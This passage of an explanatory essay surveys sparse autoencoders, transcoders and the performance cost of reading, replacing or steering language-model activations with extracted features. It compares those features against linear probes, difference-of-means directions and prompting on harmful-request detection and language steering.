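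This comparison is limited, though, because the teacher and the bottleneck use the same fixed image network. A network trained end to end on skin lesions might beat both. The teacher also receives an average over all regions of the image, while the bottleneck receives each feature's strongest value in any region. A small lesion could disappear in the average and still activate a feature strongly, so a bottleneck that matches this teacher may have lost some information and gained some that the teacher never had.

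Leakage also takes a different form here. A feature's name can be wrong, but the feature cannot depart from an official meaning because nobody defined it in advance. If a feature responds to dark borders and also to the rulers that doctors place beside some lesions, the name "dark border" describes only part of what it detects. Stammer and colleagues propose editing images to see which changes affect a feature, and having a person check the proposed names. This is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. They warn that even a correctly named feature may predict the label for the wrong reason. For example, a ruler would do so if doctors mostly measured the lesions that already worried them.

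## Sparse autoencoders and the loss when features replace a model's activations

Stammer and colleagues could work with a small selection of SAE features because each of their image tasks had a limited set of answers. A large language model answers questions on almost any subject, so a full list of its concepts might have millions of entries. Researchers can now extract lists that long from models trained purely for performance. If such a list captured everything a model does, the hospital could use the best language model available and still understand how it works, with no trade-off.

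### Superposition

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activation*. Each number in the list is a *neuron*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuit Tracing* that neurons often represent a mixture of many unrelated concepts, when ideally each would represent one. For example, the hospital might find a neuron that is active for kidney disease, French verbs and tennis scores, and learn nothing from it.

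The usual explanation is *superposition*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the two hypotheses behind it, which are that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and that it fits in more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are close to it. Two random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%.

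The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts. Each concept gets a direction of length one in a plane, and the directions are 120° apart:

**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

An activation's score against a direction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only the first concept, which is correct. If the first two concepts are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them scores 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. Text plausibly meets this condition, because any given concept, such as kidneys or tennis, is absent from most sentences.

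### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to try to recover the directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. Researchers run a trained language model on a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE on them, leaving the language model unchanged.

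The SAE has two parts. Its *encoder* turns an activation **h** into a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **h** + *b*ᵢ).

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned numbers for feature *i*, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

**ĥ** = **b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …

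In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …),

if every direction has length one. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, puts a price λ on the total strength of the features, so training leaves most of them at zero for any given token. Without some such pressure, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the original activation.

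In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method called TopK. The SAE keeps the *k* highest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error. A third version, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the plane and uses the same directions in its encoder. For the activation (0.9, 0.3), the scores are 0.9, −0.19 and −0.71. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only the first feature, at a strength of 0.9, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0). The squared length of the activation is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the lost part, (0, 0.3), accounts for 0.09 of that, or 10%.

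| Description of (0.9, 0.3) | Reconstruction | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, TopK | (0.9, 0) | 10% |
| One feature, L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 | (0.7, 0) | 14% |
| Two features, with strengths 1.07 and 0.35 | (0.9, 0.3) | None |

The L1 penalty loses more because it grows with each feature's strength, whereas TopK limits only the number of active features. At λ = 0.4, the description of the activation that minimizes error plus penalty uses only the first feature and sets its strength too low, at 0.7. Gao and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and found that TopK avoids it.

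The last row of the table shows that using two features would eliminate the error. Adding a fourth direction pointing at (0.9, 0.3) would also eliminate it, with only one feature active. An SAE can therefore reduce its error by using more features per token or a larger dictionary, but neither change is necessarily an improvement. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature each, and would be completely uninteresting. Each feature could then apply to a single activation and show nothing about what that activation has in common with others.

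### Naming the features

Researchers can name these features as they do those of an image network, using passages of text instead of images. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes having a capable language model summarise the passages on which each feature is strongest. Researchers can then label far more features than they could by reading the passages themselves.

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched that description for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. When the feature was strongly active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. When it was weakly active, the text might be about a similar bridge or another tourist attraction. The researchers chose this feature and three others for close study because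 their meanings were straightforward, so the result shows that some features are clear but doesn't establish that most are.

A label can fit all the examples on which a feature is active and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic method gave the label "stop" a high score because the label covered all the feature's activations, even though it also covered many sentences on which the feature was inactive. They expect such mistakes to become more serious in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. They also concede that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept well enough.

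### The Claude and GPT-4 runs

Early SAEs worked on small models, including one with a single layer, but researchers did not know whether the method would work on the models people use. In 2024, two teams reported that it did. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used 40 billion tokens of text to train one on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

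| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

A *dead* feature is one that was not active on any of 10 million tokens. Some may represent extremely rare concepts, but most are probably wasted capacity. Gao and colleagues reduced the waste by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and by adding a training term that trains the dead features to account for some of the remaining error. As a result, their dictionary had more live features than the largest one for Claude, even though it was half the size.

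The features were often abstract. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs only on text, but found some features that were active for the same concept in several languages and in pictures. One kind of feature was active both for code with security flaws and for general discussion of such flaws.

On average, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active for each token in Claude. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Whether that loss matters depends on how the hospital uses the features.

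### Reading, replacing and editing

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise doctors' notes. Staff could copy the model's activations into an SAE and see which features are active, while the model continues with the original activations. The features are then a post-hoc explanation, so reading them doesn't reduce the model's performance, however poor the SAE is. But a feature list that misses 35% of the variance in the activations may leave out the part that determined the summary.

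The hospital could instead replace each activation **h** with its reconstruction **ĥ** before passing it to later layers. Those layers would then receive only what the features capture, so nothing else from this layer could influence the summary. But the model's predictions usually get worse, because the features miss some of the information in **h**.

Finally, the hospital could *edit* the features and keep the rest. Let **e** = **h** − **ĥ** be the reconstruction error, **z** the list of strengths and **z**′ the edited list. If *D* is the table of feature directions, the new activation is

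**h**′ = **b** + *D***z**′ + **e** = **h** + *D*(**z**′ − **z**).

If nobody changes a strength, **h**′ equals **h** and the model behaves as before. In the earlier example in the plane, the SAE described (0.9, 0.3) by the first feature with a strength of 0.9. Setting that strength to zero gives (0, 0.3) if the error is kept and (0, 0) if it is left out. Most demonstrations of *steering* with SAE features keep the error. In one from *Qwen-Scope*, for example, a model had mixed Chinese text into its answer to an English question, and suppressing a feature for Chinese stopped this.

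When the SAE's error is kept, inserting the SAE does not reduce performance, but editing a feature still can. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened a feature connected with refusing requests in Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. On one set of test questions, the model's refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Strengthening the feature further reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost none, probably because the change disrupted the model's reasoning in general.

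An edit needs only one useful direction, so it can also succeed when the features describe the model poorly overall. Of the three uses, only replacing the activations measures how much of the model's performance the features preserve.

### GPT-4 with its autoencoder inserted

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE and measured how well the model predicted text. The altered model's loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They also reported that the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, which seems to contradict the first result.

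The 98.2% compares the SAE with no information at all. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula:

share recovered = (*L*_zero − *L*_SAE) / (*L*_zero − *L*_intact).

*L*_intact is the loss of the unmodified model, *L*_SAE is the loss with reconstructed activations, and *L*_zero is the loss when every number in the activation is zero. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and the model with zeroed activations a loss of 10. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of

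10 − 0.982 × (10 − 2) = 2.14.

Inserting the SAE raises the loss by 0.14. Developers spend a great deal of money to lower loss by this much, even though it is small beside a gap of 8. For example, if ten times as much computing power lowers a model's loss by 7%, then lowering it from 2.14 to 2.00 takes a tenfold increase, and inserting the SAE undoes that improvement.

Zeroed activations are an easy baseline to beat because the activation at that layer contains nearly everything the earlier layers have computed. Without it, the model does far worse than a simple program that predicts words by how common they are. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that even a very poor reconstruction can get a high score. The score also depends on the zeroed model's loss. If that loss were 20 instead of 10, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.32 with the reconstruction.

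The comparison with computing power is much more informative, but a model trained with a tenth of the computing power may still do many tasks well. The comparison doesn't mean that the features hold 10% of what GPT-4 knows, or that the model gets 90% of its answers wrong. Two models with the same average loss can also fail on different tasks, so the hospital couldn't tell from this figure whether summaries of medical notes would suffer more or less than other tasks. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, and they suspect that this is too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

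A higher loss also does not prove that the reconstruction has lost information. Later layers are trained on activations in a particular form, and a reconstruction may contain a fact in a form they cannot use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its guarantees apply to new classifiers trained on the reconstructions and do not imply that the original model's fixed weights can use them.

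### Would a larger dictionary remove the loss?

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary grows, and that the rise in the model's loss falls with it. If this continued without limit, a big enough dictionary would bring the interpretability cost as close to zero as anyone wanted. But their formula for GPT-4 fitted the data much better when it included some error that no increase in dictionary size can remove. For *n* features with *k* active, the formula for the share of variance left unexplained is

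exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*).

The second part does not contain *n*. Putting numbers into the formula gives the following:

| Active features per token | Unexplained with 16 million features | Unexplained with an unlimited dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 23% | 18% |

With 128 active features, going from 16 million features to an unlimited number would remove only about a quarter of the error. This estimate is extrapolated from a formula that a better training method could change. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the remaining error could be unstructured noise in the activations. If the model doesn't use that noise, losing it would not affect predictions. They also suggest that activations may contain kinds of structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express. In that case the loss would come from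 the form of the explanation, as it does when a GAM has to approximate a pattern that depends on four variables at once.

Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held constant, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A dictionary large enough for GPT-4 would probably be too small for a more capable successor.

The 10% figure is also generous because it counts every feature, including those that nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2, a much smaller model, to see how much performance would remain if a model could use only the parts that people can interpret. They automatically generated an explanation for each feature as short word patterns, predicted the feature's strength from the explanation alone, and ran GPT-2 with the predicted strengths. This did better than a description of GPT-2 that uses only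 pairs of neighbouring words. That baseline is weak, but the word patterns were deliberately simple, and better explanations might do much better. This test comes closest to measuring the interpretability cost as defined for the hospital's score card, because it excludes features that nobody understands.

### Dictionaries since 2024

Later teams have mostly trained many smaller dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 128,000 features per dictionary, 50 or 100 of them active at a time. It reports that almost all of the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features. He and colleagues released SAEs for three Qwen3 models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Each dictionary has 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the "millions" in their title refers to the total across dictionaries. The smallest model, for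 example, has 65,000 features at each of three places in 28 layers, or about 5.5 million in total.

He and colleagues plotted the loss after replacement for each layer. Allowing more active features generally reduced this loss but had little effect on the variance explained. Reconstructing the first two layers did little damage, layers 2 to 4 were much harder to reconstruct, and later layers were easier again. A larger dictionary did not always help. When the SAE reconstructed the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, a dictionary of 65,000 features gave less stable results than one of 16,000.

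Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show why variance explained can be a poor measure of an SAE's quality. In many language models, a few numbers in the activation become enormous on certain tokens, often the first one in a passage. At the middle layers they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction can explain most of the variance even if it handles everything else badly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but 99.89% lay along the dominant direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest, where most of the content is.

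Their remedy is a bypass. Before the SAE sees the activation, they remove the part along the dominant direction, and they add it back unchanged to the reconstruction. The SAE can then use all its features for the content. The table gives the loss for five models on held-out text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Unmodified | With an ordinary SAE | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 3.30 | 3.29 |
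| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 2.96 | 2.96 |

A 0.1 rise in loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. The bypass reduced the rise by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.6% and 11% for the other eight models that Delisle and Tan tested.

The two Pythia models can be compared in the same way as GPT-4, because they belong to the same family and were evaluated on the same test. With an ordinary SAE inserted, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which has a fifth as many parameters. With the bypass, the larger model was again slightly better. But Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries, of at most about 16,000 features for these five models, and trained them on only 5 million tokens. Larger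 dictionaries trained on more tokens would probably increase the loss less. The bypass also passes through one unexplained number per token, like the side channels that restored accuracy in concept bottlenecks, though it is far narrower.

Other new papers also report smaller losses. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that its method raises the loss of GPT-2 Small less than competing SAEs, at every dictionary size and on both text collections tested. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better reconstructions than the leading SAEs from a standard benchmark, mainly on two models with 160 million and 2 billion parameters. These results suggest that part of the loss comes from imperfect training methods and will continue to shrink. They can't show whether the 10% figure for GPT-4 is out of date, because all these models are far smaller and the loss appears harder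 to reduce in large ones.

### Transcoders and replacement models

An SAE describes the activation at one layer, but not how the model computed it from the layer before. To explain from start to finish how the model produced a summary of a patient's notes, the hospital would need to know how the features at each layer lead to those at the next. A *transcoder* imitates part of this computation. It takes the input to an MLP layer, one of the blocks that process each token's activation separately, and uses a few active features from a large set to predict the layer's output, rather than reconstructing the input as an SAE does. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability, in models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

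Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a variant called the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is the sum of the contributions from all features at layers 1 to ℓ. This shortens the explanations, because a single feature can replace what might otherwise be a chain of similar features in successive layers.

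"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes a *replacement model*, which swaps all of a model's MLP layers for transcoder features and keeps the attention layers. This is a much harder test than inserting one SAE, because the features have to replace part of the computation at every layer. In a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The paper also describes transcoders with up to 30 million features trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, but the 50% figure is for the small model.

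The size of this loss depends on the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text. Because the original was right in every test case, each disagreement was a mistake by the replacement, and accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Part of that fall comes from how the cases were chosen, since any other model would do worse on tokens selected because the original got them right. A fair comparison would also include tokens that the original got wrong, some of which the replacement might get right.

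Replacing every layer can make a model perform poorly even when each replacement is accurate on its own, because each layer receives input that earlier replacements have already distorted. The small model has 17 MLP layers. If each replacement independently made 4% of the remaining correct answers wrong, about 50% of the originally correct answers would still be correct after all 17 replacements (0.96¹⁷).

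Ameisen and colleagues use such a model to study the original and do not propose to deploy it. They build a *local replacement model* for one prompt at a time. This version adds each layer's reconstruction error back in, which preserves the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also explains, and it fixes the pattern of which tokens attend to which. With these changes, its output matches the original model's exactly.

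The match is exact by construction, so it doesn't measure the quality of the features. If every feature were switched off, the error terms would account for everything and the output would still be the same. The features should be judged by how much of the path to the answer goes through them instead of the error terms, and by whether changing one affects the original model as the explanation predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that such changes generally had the expected kind of effect, with some deviations.

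One of their examples shows what an explanation looks like. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the researchers' graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". The graph is easy to follow, but it is simplified, and each box stands for a group of similar features. Automatic pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. A doctor reading a model's summary of a patient's notes might first want to know which words the model attended to.

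## Extracted features against simpler methods on practical tasks

Running a language model on reconstructed activations makes its predictions worse, but the hospital could leave the model as it is and use the features for other tasks, such as detecting dangerous requests or changing how the model answers. Simpler tools can do the same jobs. If an alarm built from features misses ten dangerous requests that a simpler alarm would have caught, the hospital misses those ten because it chose readable features, even though the language model itself is no worse.

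### Detecting and steering

The usual tool for detection is a *linear probe*. Somebody collects examples, say 1,000 requests labelled harmful or harmless, and records the model's activation **h** for each one. A program then learns one weight for each number in the activation, and the probe raises the alarm when

**w** · **h** + *b* > 0.

An alarm based on an SAE uses the strengths of a few features instead:

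*v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₖ*z*ₖ + *b* > 0.

If most of a classifier's score comes from extracted features for "poison" and "avoiding detection", staff can see why it raised an alarm. A linear probe spreads its weights over thousands of unlabeled numbers, so staff see only the result.

To change the model's behaviour, the hospital can write an instruction into the prompt, *fine-tune* the model (train it further on examples of the desired behaviour), or add a direction to its activations. The simplest such direction is the *difference of means*. For example, subtracting the average activation for English text from the average for Polish text gives a direction that should make the model more likely to write Polish. If the Polish average were (4, 1) and the English average were (1, 2), the direction would be (3, −1), and adding half of it to an activation of (2, 2) would give (3.5, 1.5). With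 an SAE, researchers instead strengthen a feature, as He and colleagues did with refusals in Qwen3-4B.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that was useful in its own right. In a 2025 post, *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described training classifiers to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's language models. They expected features to help most with unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the harm itself, while a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones.

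The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, taking the harmful ones from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added *jailbreaks* (wordings designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse) to harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. A further 3,850 prompts came from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

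The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on held-out prompts of the familiar kind and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. A classifier with about 20 features fit them and did very well on held-out prompts of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

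Part of the loss came from information missing from the features. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations had an AUC about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues could not tell what else went wrong. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not represent it with a short list of features. The dictionary may also have lacked some of the relevant concepts or captured them imprecisely, which better training might fix. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and other teams' negative results, although they expect SAEs to remain useful for some purposes.

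Marks, who has used SAE features in his own research, disputed what the experiment tests. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe, because classifiers that depend on a few concepts may not handle unfamiliar data better. On this view, the result is evidence about a general idea in interpretability and only weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a score slightly below the probe's would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means the SAEs failed to find the right concept. The dispute matters for predicting whether better SAEs would help, but a hospital choosing an alarm today would catch more harmful requests with the probe either way.

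### Detection on 113 datasets

A result from one task could reflect an unlucky choice of task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Its main experiments also used Gemma 2 9B. Two of the researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

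Kantamneni and colleagues simulated the choice of someone who wants the best classifier and does not mind how it works. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the raw activations, kept whichever did best on validation data, and measured its AUC on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE-based classifiers among the options, each using the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

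With plenty of balanced data, an SAE-based classifier came out best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra option can do this if it sometimes looks best on the validation data by luck. The researchers had expected features to be more useful in harder conditions, so they created four:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE features |
|---|---|---|
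| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalance | Between 5% and 95% "yes" examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels reversed | No average improvement |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on eight datasets | Often worse than a linear probe |

For the last two conditions, the study compared an SAE-based classifier directly with a linear probe, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

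The choice of features may explain the result for scarce data. Learning theory suggests that a small set of simple models should do well when there are few examples, but picking even a few features from a huge dictionary means choosing among many models. Suppose that each of a million features were on or off at random. With ten labelled examples, about 1,000 of the features would match all ten labels by chance. Real features are mostly off, so fewer would match, but the choice still gives the classifier more flexibility than a short list of features suggests.

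In one dataset, a single feature that detected the phrase "living room" failed on shifted data. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it responded to the English words and was not active on the French translation. A person who saw only the English examples could easily have thought it represented the general concept of a living room.

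The researchers also had a language model remove features that looked irrelevant, as a doctor might. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. Marks would consider this kind of test fairer to SAEs because it uses the features' meanings.

These datasets have worked fairly well as a test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a measure based on them was the most reliable of those it audited.

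### How the baseline changes the result

Some earlier studies had found an advantage for SAE features. In 2024 a team at Anthropic reported that features were slightly better than a probe at detecting misuse related to biology. Their classifier used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, a step called *max-pooling*, while Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments used only the last token. Pooling could matter a lot to the hospital, because the last token's activation may contain little information about an overdose mentioned in the second line of a long note.

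The Anthropic team also max-pooled the raw activations for their comparison. That makes sense for features, each of which should represent one concept, but much less for raw numbers that mix many concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly. They therefore built a stronger competitor, which learns how much attention to give each token as well as what to look for in it:

score = Σₜ *a*ₜ(**h**ₜ · **v**), where *a*ₜ = exp(**h**ₜ · **q**) / Σₛ exp(**h**ₛ · **q**).

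Here **h**ₜ is the activation for token *t*, and the probe learns both **q** and **v**. The competitor greatly changed how often SAE features won:

| SAE-based classifier | Competitor | Share of datasets where SAE features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Ordinary methods, last token only | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Ordinary methods, last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and max-pooled | Better of last token and learned attention | 8.7% |

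A study that ran only the comparisons in the first two rows could have reported that features win on about a fifth of tasks. Much of that success came from looking at the whole prompt, which an ordinary probe can also do. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as part of a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had worked hard to improve the alternative.

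The same problem affects one of the most favourable results, by Gallifant and colleagues (2025). According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that study found that SAE-based classifiers beat other methods on safety-related datasets, but the classifiers used every token while the competing probes used only one. The classifiers also recorded only whether each feature was on or off, and they used the whole dictionary. A verdict that depends on thousands of features is hard to follow even if each one has a clear name, which weakens the case for readability.

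The weak baseline may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that both groups tested pooling, and that only an experiment with the same model, data, choice of features and classifier could identify the cause. I think Kantamneni and colleagues' result is the better guide for now, because they tested many more kinds of task and put real effort into the alternative methods.

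### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for concept detection and for steering on two sizes of Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each model. For every concept, a language model wrote training texts, some with the concept and some without.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in the concept. Asked for a pasta recipe and steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, it should still give a usable recipe. Another language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on how well it followed the instruction, and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

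3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any scale makes the whole score zero, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forever scores zero.

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, methods that use activations directly, such as the difference of means, did best. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

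The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so in principle the SAE had a feature for each one. But those descriptions were generated automatically, and a feature with a wrong description steers the model towards the wrong thing. The methods that learn a direction also had the advantage of 144 labelled texts per concept, which the SAE did not have. By Wu and colleagues' figures, the 144 texts for each concept cost less than a cent in total.

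Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction per concept from such labels, and it was competitive at both detection and steering. The labelled texts define each direction, so people know what it is for. The method therefore offers part of what makes features attractive without needing an SAE, if someone can name the concept beforehand.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs because it chose features badly. They selected features using posts from question-and-answer websites, whose users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. Steering with these features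 then scored close to the published result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that poor descriptions were part of the problem. It is weaker evidence that features can generally match fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a good feature, while the fine-tuning score came from Wu and colleagues' unfiltered concepts. A hospital usually starts with a concept it cares about, and the dictionary may not contain a feature for it. The new method also needs labelled texts, which the hospital could use to compute a difference of means instead.

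Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is partly valid if the aim is to judge how well researchers understand activations, but a hospital that just wants better answers has no reason to rule out prompting when it works.

### Steering towards a language

Prompting does not always win. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen language. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance. These are the averages over the 32 target languages:

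| Method | Right language (%) | Relevance (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means on raw activations | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Direction taken from a linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
| Difference of means on SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The linear probes identified a text's language with over 99% accuracy in the later layers, but their directions worked poorly for steering the model. A direction that separates two languages well does not necessarily make the model switch between them.

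The SAE version of difference-of-means averages the feature strengths for each language, strengthens or weakens the features according to the difference, and keeps the reconstruction error. By the formula for editing features, this adds one fixed direction to the activation, as the direct method does. But the SAE's direction can include only what the features capture about a language. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the gap between the methods may come from reconstruction error or from poor coverage of some languages in the SAE's training data. The SAE method scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, where the direct method scored 84.6.

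The scores of 84.5 and 42.3 come from different layers, 20 for the direct method and 25 for the SAE. The researchers chose the best setting they found for each method, but public SAEs existed for only five layers. Layer 20 was one of them, so moving the SAE method there would probably not have helped. The strength setting is a bigger worry, because the paper's discussion reports that the SAE method did best at 15, but its list of final settings gives 5. If the final test used 5, the score of 42.3 may be too low. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that one complete procedure outperformed another, but that the result cannot isolate the SAE as the cause.

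A 2025 study by Chou and colleagues had more success with the same kind of task. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, it got the target language up to 90% of the time by changing a single SAE feature. The 90% figure is a best case, whereas the table averages over 32 languages, including Tibetan and Maltese. Still, editing one well-chosen feature may work better than editing all of them in proportion to a difference in averages.

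The weak result for prompting also depends on the model. On Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, prompting scored 90.2 and the direct direction scored 83.1. No public SAE existed for that model.

### Search

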